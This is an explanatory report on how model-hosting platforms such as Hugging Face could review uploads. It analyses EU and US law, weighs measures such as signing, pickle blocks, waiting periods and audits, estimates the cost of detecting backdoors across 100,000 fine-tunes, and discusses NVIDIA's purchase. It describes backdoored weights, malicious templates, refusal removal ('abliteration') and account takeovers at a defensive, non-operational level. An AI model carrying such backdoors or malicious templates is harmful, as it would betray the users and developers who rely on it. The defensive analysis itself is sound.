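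The 73% figure is uncertain. Bouchaud and Semenzin treat it as a lower limit because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. But they recorded no accounts, to protect users' privacy, so a few persistent people could have sent many of the requests. People making ordinary edits may also prefer well-known Spaces, which would leave a new one with an unusually large share of users looking for something else. The other two tests are stronger evidence about the platform because they don't depend on who visited.

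On 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Delangue about the findings, in a letter released through Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked what review Hugging Face applied before a Space became public and requested answers by 20 August. According to the letter, the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards but had said filtering prompts or outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible.

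That is clearly true of downloaded models, which run on other people's machines. It is less convincing for Spaces, many of which run on Hugging Face's own hardware. Each Space has its own code, so one filter might not work for all of them, but this doesn't explain why the most popular image editors had no filter.

### The main laws

Gorwa and Veale wrote in 2024 that model platforms were in "a sort of regulatory vacuum". Lawmakers had designed EU platform law mainly for social media, and AI law mainly for developers and the companies that use AI. The EU has since banned one kind of AI tool, and the US has passed a law on intimate images, but none of the main laws requires a platform to examine ordinary models before publishing them.

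| Law | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Check before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Host | Act on notices of illegal content | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider, often the uploader | Document the model and its training data | Only for the most powerful models, by the provider |
| EU AI Act, ban on nudification | Provider and professional user | Don't supply or use such systems | Provider needs safeguards in place |
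| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Keep products secure and report flaws under attack | Yes, by the manufacturer, from December 2027 |
| US Section 230 | Nobody | Protects hosts from many lawsuits | None |
| US Take It Down Act | Person posting an image, and host | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | None |

### The Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material a user has stored if the host doesn't know about it, or acts quickly once it does. Hosts must give people a way to report such material. A sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A host could often do this for a model whose name describes an illegal purpose, but would find it much harder for a general image editor that some people misuse.

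Governments can't impose a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store. A host such as Hugging Face can still search uploads for illegal material voluntarily, and doing so in good faith doesn't by itself remove its legal immunity.

The strictest duties, including yearly assessments of systemic risks, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face is probably below that threshold, since NVIDIA put its users worldwide at more than 18 million. However, the Act's count can include visitors without accounts. Gorwa and Veale note that smaller platforms must still enforce their own terms proportionately. If Hugging Face removed a model but left similar ones online, the model's publisher could try to use this rule, but it doesn't guarantee identical treatment.

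It is unclear how far the immunity covers Spaces. In a 2011 case involving eBay, the EU's highest court held that a marketplace can lose its protection by taking an active role, such as promoting sellers' offers. Hugging Face ranks Spaces and supplies computing power for them, so a claimant could argue that it does more than store files. The company could reply that the ranking is automatic and that users write the code.

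### The AI Act and people who modify models

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model and puts it on the market under their own name, even for free. On an open platform, the provider is often the uploader. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the July changes.

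Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must also test them and reduce the risks. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. European Commission guidelines suggest this happens particularly when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and a court could interpret the Act differently.

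Few hobbyists will come near that threshold. Suppose the base model behind the dental software firm's file was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, and the fine-tuner used 100 million. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the fine-tuning used about 0.001% as much as the original training. Abliteration can use even less. The threshold is easy to apply, but it has little to do with how dangerous a change is. Someone who removes all of a model's refusals would normally stay below it, while a company that gave the same model long, harmless further training might exceed it.

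Whether the platform itself counts as a distributor under the EU's AI Act is disputed. The Act defines a distributor as anyone other than the provider or importer who makes an AI system available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Read literally, this could include Hugging Face. But the Act leaves the Digital Services Act's immunity rules untouched, and Gorwa and Veale warned that treating online marketplaces as distributors would conflict with those rules. This may matter little in practice, because the Act's specific duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. Separately, market surveillance authorities can order online services to take material down.

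### The EU's ban on nudification

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. The Act's ban on AI-generated intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers placing a system that generates such material on the market, putting it into service, or using it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

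Of these laws, the EU ban on AI nudification apps comes closest to requiring a check before a model goes online. Providers must have adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they put a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). An open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from the ban. But the provider decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and no outside reviewer has to approve them first.

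Courts haven't had time to settle what the ban means for model platforms. The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may be only a model until someone adds the software to run it. A Space is more clearly a system. Its developer would usually be the provider, but a regulator might argue that Hugging Face helps put it into service by running it.

Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as also covering people who create such images, but the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of a deployer (its term for the person or organisation using a system). Other law may still apply to them, since a 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to create such material and then share it publicly.

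### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers from September 2026 to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 to meet the remaining requirements. These include assessing a product's security before selling it and taking care when using other people's components, including open-source ones.

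Most model uploads probably fall outside the Act, because it doesn't cover open-source software that its developers supply without commercial activity. The Act's introduction also states that merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. It is uncertain whether a paid model's weights count as software, because the Act defines software in terms of computer code. Custom code for loading the model would more clearly count.

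Even where the Act applies, it concerns cybersecurity, so a manufacturer could comply with a model that is safe to open but gives bad medical advice.

### Section 230 and the Take It Down Act

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. Section 230 doesn't require hosts to check anything, and they don't lose its protection just because they moderate content.

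Section 230 probably protects a platform that only stores a user's model. Protection is less certain when the platform also runs the model, because Section 230 does not cover content that a service helped create. A court would have to decide whether an image generated in a Space came only from the user and the Space's developer, or partly from the company whose computers ran the model.

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, services that mainly host user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

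If the Act covers Hugging Face, the removal duty would apply to a sample image on a model's page. It wouldn't obviously apply to the model that made the image, because the duty concerns pictures and videos. Someone could therefore get a picture taken down, but people could still use the model to make another if it stayed online. The person could still report the model under Hugging Face's own policy.

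### The firm's legal position

None of these laws required anyone to check the GGUF copy before the dental software firm found it. The unknown account probably isn't a provider under the Commission's guidelines, because it only converted an existing model, which involves little or no training. Hugging Face has apparently received no complaint about the file. The firm has few duties as long as only its own programmers use the assistant.

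That would change if the firm built the model into its scheduling software and sold the product in the EU. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act would make the firm responsible for checking the components it uses, including free ones. The developer has already recorded the file's hash, compared its template and kept the test logs. That would be a reasonable start, but the firm would still have no record of who made the file.

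## Choosing review measures for a platform

Hugging Face and its competitors are mostly free under the law to decide how much to check. Some improvements, such as rewording a label, would take an afternoon, while examining every model would require a permanent staff. The table lists nine measures, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and the meanings of "safe" that each supports.

| Measure | Claims it supports | Who mainly pays |
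|---|---|---|
| Labels that say "not examined" | None, but prevents false confidence in loading | Platform |
| Verified publishers and retired names | Origin | Platform |
| Signing | Origin | Publishers |
| Default blocks on risky formats | Loading | Publishers and users of older models |
| Delay or low visibility for new accounts | Loading, and behaviour to some extent | New publishers |
| Review above a download threshold | Loading, behaviour, purpose | Platform |
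| Notices after a removal | Whichever claim turned out to be false | Platform and makers of loading software |
| Independent audits | Behaviour | Publishers or customers |
| Review of every upload | Loading, behaviour, purpose | Platform, and everyone who has to wait |

### Labels, names and signatures

Hugging Face already knows which scanners could read a file. It could drop the word "Safe" and show "Not examined" when no scanner could read the file and "No malware found" otherwise. The two harmful Skops files in the test by Digregorio and colleagues would then have been labelled "Not examined". Digregorio and colleagues complain that platforms and software libraries often deal with risk by shifting responsibility to the user. A "Not examined" label does that too, but at least the user would know. People would soon ignore the label if it appeared on every page, so it should appear only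 on files that no scanner could read.

Retiring the names of deleted accounts takes almost as little effort. GitHub has done a version of this since 2018. If people copied a project more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or deleted the account, nobody else can reuse the project's full name. Some good names become unavailable, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of preventing the account takeovers that Unit 42 demonstrated.

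Verifying publishers takes staff time. A platform could verify individuals as well as organisations by letting people prove that they control a website or a long-standing GitHub account. Verification doesn't prevent attackers from taking over a genuine account. In September 2025, an attacker tricked a well-known developer on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software packages, into giving up a login and published harmful versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. Other developers spotted the attack within about two hours. Because the account was genuine, a verification badge would only have made the victims more confident. Verified accounts therefore also need strong login protection, ideally a physical security key.

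Signing can limit the damage from a stolen login if the publisher keeps the signing key separate from the account. Standards bodies and governments have mostly focused on this kind of measure. OpenSSF released the first full version of its model-signing software in April 2025. That January, the British government had published a voluntary code of practice on AI security, under which developers should publish hashes of the model components they release. The European standards body ETSI adopted a version of the code in April. Both are aimed at people who make and use models, and neither includes any review by the host.

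Hobbyists may find signing a nuisance, and a missing signature means little while most publishers don't sign. A platform could avoid both problems by requiring signatures only from organisations with a badge. An official-looking page without a signature would then be suspicious, and hobbyists could still upload without signing.

### Blocking pickle by default

A platform could refuse new pickle uploads, or its download tool could skip pickle files unless the user asks for them. Nguyen and colleagues call for stronger protections of this kind in the software that loads models.

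An immediate ban on existing files would break a lot of working software. The flagged sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues found often in public code also runs in 82 Spaces, and five repositories include it in packaged software meant for real use. Digregorio and colleagues also note that many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX, a format that restricts a model to a fixed set of operations.

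A gradual approach avoids most of this damage. Keras already shows a warning when someone loads a model in its older format. A platform could start with warnings, convert popular files in an isolated environment, and refuse new pickle uploads only when there is no good reason to use the format.

Blocking pickle files would have stopped attacks like the ones MalHug found, but not the five Malspark models, which were all GGUF. Format blocks are still worth having because pickle attacks are easy to carry out, though attackers have already started moving to other formats.

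### A waiting period for new accounts

A platform could leave a new account's model out of search results and the trending list for the first week, while keeping it available through its direct link. The delay would give outsiders time to find problems before many people download the model.

Software packages offer some evidence that waiting works. In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten attacks that had spread through packages and found that eight lasted less than a week. Waiting seven days before installing every new version would have avoided those eight. The Malspark models lasted between four and seven days, so the same habit would have protected most people from them too.

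Security companies that scan new uploads don't need victims to alert them, so they could still discover an attack if all users waited to use new models. These companies need access from the start, which is a good reason to hide new models from search rather than withhold them completely.

Attackers can still get through by waiting, and the one behind the fake OpenAI release had apparently been on the platform for nearly two weeks. Because a publisher can make a model more dangerous later, as Mir2k did, the waiting period should restart whenever an unproven account changes a template or adds code. The waiting period would also disadvantage honest newcomers. A student who publishes a model alongside a paper would lose a week of attention, though the link in the paper would still work.

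A platform can also freeze uploads that people report. Since August 2024, administrators of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, have been able to quarantine a reported project. While they investigate, nobody can install the project and its owner can't change it. By the end of that year, they had quarantined about 140 projects and released only one. This suggests that a platform can freeze suspicious uploads quickly without hurting many honest publishers, provided someone competent looks at the reports first. The administrators chose which reports to act on, so these figures don't show what share of all reports were right.

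### Review at a download threshold

A platform could have a person examine any model that passes, say, 1,000 downloads. The reviewer would read the custom code, compare the template with the official one and run behaviour tests. They could also judge the model's purpose, which no scanner can do well.

The download threshold for review has to be low to catch attacks like Malspark. On 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total, and the most downloaded had 1,488 of them. The other four shared the remaining 940, so a threshold of 1,000 would have triggered a review of only one model, and only after 1,000 downloads.

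Fake downloads are less of a problem here because an attacker who inflates a model's count to make it look popular also brings its review forward. At its average rate of almost four downloads a second, the fake OpenAI release would have passed 1,000 downloads in under five minutes. Someone could inflate the counts of thousands of harmless models to keep the reviewers busy, but a platform could order the queue using only downloads that don't look automated.

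### Warning people who already have the file

Removing a page doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The platform often can't contact these people, because most public models don't require a login. It could require one and record each download, but the record would show which models every person and company uses.

A public list of the hashes of removed files would avoid this. The software that loads a model would fetch the list, calculate the hash of the file on the user's machine and refuse to open a match unless the user insisted. The platform wouldn't need to know who had the file. An attacker can change one byte to give a new upload a different hash, but copies people had already downloaded would still match the list.

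A check at loading could also reach people who never visited the model's page. Nguyen and colleagues found code that refers to flagged models in 185 software packages, whose users may not know that a model is involved. An email to the original downloader wouldn't help these users, but the check would if the package used up-to-date software. Because many developers already use flagged models, a warning that stops the model from loading is likely to work better than one they have to read.

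The list should contain only confirmed attacks. If a platform also added models that broke its content policy, it could interfere with lawful files on other people's computers.

### Independent audits

An auditor examines one version of a model and publishes a signed report on what they tested and found. An audit can provide better evidence about behaviour than any of the cheaper measures, because the auditor can spend weeks on a single model and has a reputation to lose.

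The usual objection to audits paid for by publishers is that the publisher also chooses the auditor. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, and they gave high ratings to many bad investments. Customers could pay instead. Fifty firms that wanted to use the same coding model could split a $50,000 audit for $1,000 each, though someone would have to organise them. Under the British code, organisations are supposed to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and a shared audit could spare small firms from each doing this alone.

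Like any test, an audit applies only to the exact files examined, so a new commit or a quantized copy needs at least a partial re-audit. An auditor also cannot rule out an undetectable backdoor. Audits therefore make sense for a few hundred heavily used models, particularly base models, because a fault in a base model can spread to thousands of fine-tunes.

### Reviewing 100,000 fine-tunes

Suppose a platform runs a backdoor detector on 100,000 new fine-tunes and holds back any model it flags until a person has checked it. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

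- 13 of the fine-tunes have a backdoor. This is about the rate at which MalHug found hostile code, because nobody knows the rate for backdoors in weights.
- The detector catches 85% of backdoored models, as Bulut's weight summary did with small ones.
- It wrongly flags 2.2% of clean models, as in the same experiment.
- A reviewer needs two hours to settle each flag and always gets it right.

The detector catches about 11 of the 13 backdoored models (13 × 0.85) and misses two. It also flags about 2,200 of the 99,987 clean models (99,987 × 0.022), so only about one flag in 200 is correct. The detector wrongly flags just 2.2% of clean models, but there are so many clean models that these false alarms far outnumber the backdoored models it catches.

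Reviewing the 2,211 flags at two hours each would take about 4,400 hours, or a year's work for two and a half people. At $100 an hour, the platform would spend about $40,000 for each backdoor it found.

Hugging Face gains about 3,500 models a day. If the detector worked on all of them, it would produce about 28,000 flags a year, and reviewing them would take 33 full-time staff and cost $5.6 million a year. In SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026), the analyst Zeus Kerravala puts Hugging Face's yearly revenue at roughly $150 million, so the reviewers would cost nearly 4% of revenue, which is expensive but not unreasonable. Checking the 3.27 million existing repositories would take another 85 person-years.

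The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Bulut tested only 320 clean models, so the actual false positive rate for models like those could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.5%. The reviewers' workload could therefore be less than half the estimate or about twice it. If only one fine-tune in 100,000 had a backdoor, about one flag in 2,600 would be correct. With 130 backdoored models, one flag in 21 would be correct.

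The two-hour review time is the weakest assumption. A reviewer could check a flag in minutes if it came with a clear clue, such as the model's tendency to use a strange web address. Without a clue, a specialist could spend a week on the model and still not know whether it has a backdoor. The detector also caught none of the backdoored adapters in Bulut's tests. If half of the 13 backdoored uploads were adapters, it would catch five or six models instead of 11.

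A second test could remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of the backdoored models that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. About 10 backdoored models and 110 clean ones would still be flagged, so one flag in 12 would be right and reviewing them would take 240 hours. In practice, two detectors that look for similar traces would probably make some of the same mistakes.

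The platform could also review only models that pass a certain number of downloads. The next table assumes that 10% of the fine-tunes pass 100 downloads and 2% pass 1,000, and that backdoors are equally common at every level of popularity.

| Fine-tunes covered | Number | Flags | Hours of review | Backdoored models caught, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 2,211 | 4,422 | 11 |
| More than 100 downloads | 10,000 | 221 | 442 | 1.1 |
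| More than 1,000 downloads | 2,000 | 44 | 88 | 0.2 |

The 1,000-download threshold cuts the review work by 98%, to 88 hours, but leaves nearly all the backdoored models online. Those 88 hours would still cover the models behind most of the site's use if the top 2% of models account for 90% of downloads, which is plausible for a site where a few models are very popular. Attackers who want many victims also need their models to become popular. If three of the 13 backdoored models passed the threshold, the review would probably catch two or three.

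The download threshold works worst against a targeted attack. An attacker who wants to get into one company's systems needs only one download, and a model with 40 downloads would never come up for review.

### What app stores achieve by reviewing everything

App stores show that a company can review millions of uploads a year. Apple reported that it reviewed nearly 7.7 million app submissions in 2024 and rejected more than 1.9 million. It testified in court in 2021 that it had about 500 reviewers. If it still has about that many, each submission gets between six and seven minutes of a reviewer's time on average, with software doing much of the reviewing.

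Apple's 1.9 million rejections include apps that crash or have misleading descriptions, so the total isn't a count of attacks. Independent evidence is more useful. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge studied app installations on 12 million Android devices. About 0.6% of installations from Google's Play store were of unwanted or malicious apps, compared with about 3.2% from alternative app markets.

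Review before publication probably explains some of this difference, but Google also scans installed apps and removes bad ones later. People who use alternative markets may also look for riskier apps, such as pirated games. Play was still the source of about two thirds of the unwanted installations because it is so large. Some attacks also get past reviewers. In February 2025, the security company Kaspersky found apps in both Apple's and Google's stores that searched users' photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

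App stores also have money that model platforms lack. Apple charges developers $99 a year and takes a share of many sales. Hugging Face lets people publish for free, and a similar fee would put off many of the hobbyists who convert and fine-tune models.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

To cause harm, an app has to do something on the phone, such as request access to the user's photos or connect to a strange server. A reviewer can look for these actions in its code or watch for them in a test. A backdoored model only produces text or images, and the harm comes later, when an agent runs a command or a person trusts a wrong answer. Without the trigger, the reviewer may have no way to make the model produce the harmful output.

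App stores and package registries also have more control after publication. A phone usually gets an app's updates from the store that supplied the app, and Google can disable a harmful app on phones that already have it. A model platform loses control of a file once someone downloads it. People can then upload the model elsewhere, quantize it or merge it with another, and each modified copy has a different hash.

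These differences concern the weights. Most attacks found on Hugging Face were in pickle files, Python code, scripts or templates, which a reviewer can read, so methods that work for software packages should work for these files too. Reviewing all new code and templates, with software doing the first pass, looks like a better use of money than reviewing all weights. It would stop attacks that are known to happen, while the benefit of searching every model's weights depends on how often weights are malicious, which nobody has measured.

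Universal screening of weights would still make sense if backdoors turned out to be common or detectors became much more accurate. A platform could estimate how common backdoors are by carefully auditing a random sample of fine-tunes. If it found none in 3,000, it could be fairly confident that methods as good as the auditors' would find backdoors in fewer than one fine-tune in 1,000. The rate could still be well above the 13 in 100,000 assumed here, but this would be the first real estimate.

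### Small publishers and the power to refuse

Every measure that makes publishing harder affects small publishers most. A large company can assign someone to manage signing keys and answer reviewers' questions. A volunteer who makes quantized copies may stop, leaving people with cheap computers fewer models they can run. False alarms also do more harm to little-known publishers. If a review wrongly holds back 2,200 models, the well-known publishers affected will probably get an answer first.

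Review also gives the platform more power over what people may share. A reviewer who opens a model to look for malware will notice that someone has removed its refusals, or that it gives unwelcome answers about a government. The earlier removal of the Xi Jinping singing models suggests this concern is realistic. A platform can reduce the risk by keeping security reviews separate from content decisions, publishing its reasons for each removal, and letting publishers appeal to someone who didn't make the decision.

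Gorwa and Veale describe how platforms have developed gating, which requires users to meet certain conditions before they can download a model. Gating suits models that are too risky to offer to everyone but too useful to ban, such as security tools with both good and bad uses. However, a determined attacker can lie on a form, and one approved user can upload a copy elsewhere. Gorwa and Veale also think platforms' attempts to control use through licences may be unsustainable. They see platforms as a possible place for regulators to intervene, if the platforms act carefully and proportionately.

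A platform's decision to remove something can be hard to trust when its owner has an interest in the outcome. In March 2021, GitHub, which Microsoft had bought in 2018, took down a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's own email server software. GitHub had a reasonable argument, because criminals were using the same flaws against thousands of organisations at the time, but critics doubted that it would have done the same for another company's product. GitHub then asked users to comment on a new policy that explicitly allowed security research of this kind but let the company restrict code that attackers were actively using.

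### NVIDIA's agreed purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face may soon have a much larger owner with interests of its own. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion toward retaining employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of NVIDIA's filing with the US financial regulator. The deal had not closed by 4 December, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that it still needed regulators' approval.

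The purchase could solve the funding problem. SiliconANGLE argues that Hugging Face was underfunded for its importance and that scanning, tracking provenance and evaluating models are all expensive. The 33 reviewers in the calculation above would cost NVIDIA about 0.04% of the purchase price each year. Hugging Face may also need more reviewers as it grows. *It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants to go from 18 million users to 100 million in the next few years. If uploads grew in proportion, the platform would gain more than 19,000 models a day.

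NVIDIA's promises are much more detailed on openness than on safety. In the announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang wrote that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and keep supporting other companies' chips and cloud services. On safety, NVIDIA said only that its resources "can help improve platform reliability, safety, model evaluation" and other services. It named no budget, deadline or specific measure, so nobody could later show that it had broken this promise.

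Even the promises about openness differ in weight. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks them, notes that three of the four are in the company's regulatory filing. The fourth, that developers won't have to use NVIDIA's computing hardware, rests on Huang's own statement. Huang left the chief executive's post on 12 November and returned on 1 December. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA changed its plans in between, but a promise by one executive may not outlast that executive's time in the job.

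The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the platform to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department declined to comment, and its questions don't mean it will oppose the purchase.

A Forrester analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* says NVIDIA would also be able to see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the technology press does. Some review measures would add to this advantage. Examining models before publication would let NVIDIA see competitors' work before the public does, and a log of every download would show it what its customers and rivals are using. This is another reason to prefer a public list of hashes to a download log.

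NVIDIA also publishes more models and data on Hugging Face than anyone else, including over 500 models. It would therefore set review rules for its own uploads and those of its competitors. It already signs the models in its own catalogue, so it could comply with a rule requiring signatures more easily than most publishers. The rule might still be good, but NVIDIA shouldn't be the only one to decide.

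Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face would remain an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team" (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). A year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA because its founders wanted to stay independent. When journalists and analysts asked whether the platform would stay open, Delangue replied that unhappy users could copy its open-source code and start their own version. Kerravala considers this threat a stronger protection than any promise, because NVIDIA is paying mainly for users' trust.

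The threat of users leaving is real. SourceForge, once the leading host for open-source software, lost many of its projects to GitHub, and it angered developers in 2015 by adding advertising software to other people's downloads. But a copy of Hugging Face's code wouldn't include its users or the record of who published what, and storing millions of models is expensive. Users would probably leave over an obvious abuse, but they are less likely to leave because reviews of rival companies' models take three days longer, which they might never discover.

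Whether Hugging Face's own team will keep the final say over platform policy, as Kerravala asks, therefore matters for safety as well as competition. An owner that wants to look neutral may avoid removing anything controversial, while one that fears regulation may remove too much. NVIDIA's filing lists government restrictions on open models as a business risk, so the company has reason to prevent scandals but also to oppose legal requirements for review. Regulators could ask NVIDIA to publish its review rules, apply them to its own models and let an outside body check a sample of decisions. These conditions would cost little compared with the purchase price and would be easier to enforce than a promise of neutrality.

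### The firm's model under stricter rules

The dental software firm's file would probably have stayed online under most of these measures. The unknown account is seven weeks old, so any waiting period would have ended. It is an individual's account with no badge, so its owner wouldn't have had to sign anything, and GGUF isn't a blocked format.

A review triggered at 1,000 downloads would have made the biggest difference. The file has 4,000, so a reviewer would have compared its template with the official one and asked about the line that the firm's developer couldn't explain. That check took the developer part of an afternoon. If even 100 of the people who downloaded the file wanted to be equally careful, each had to repeat it.
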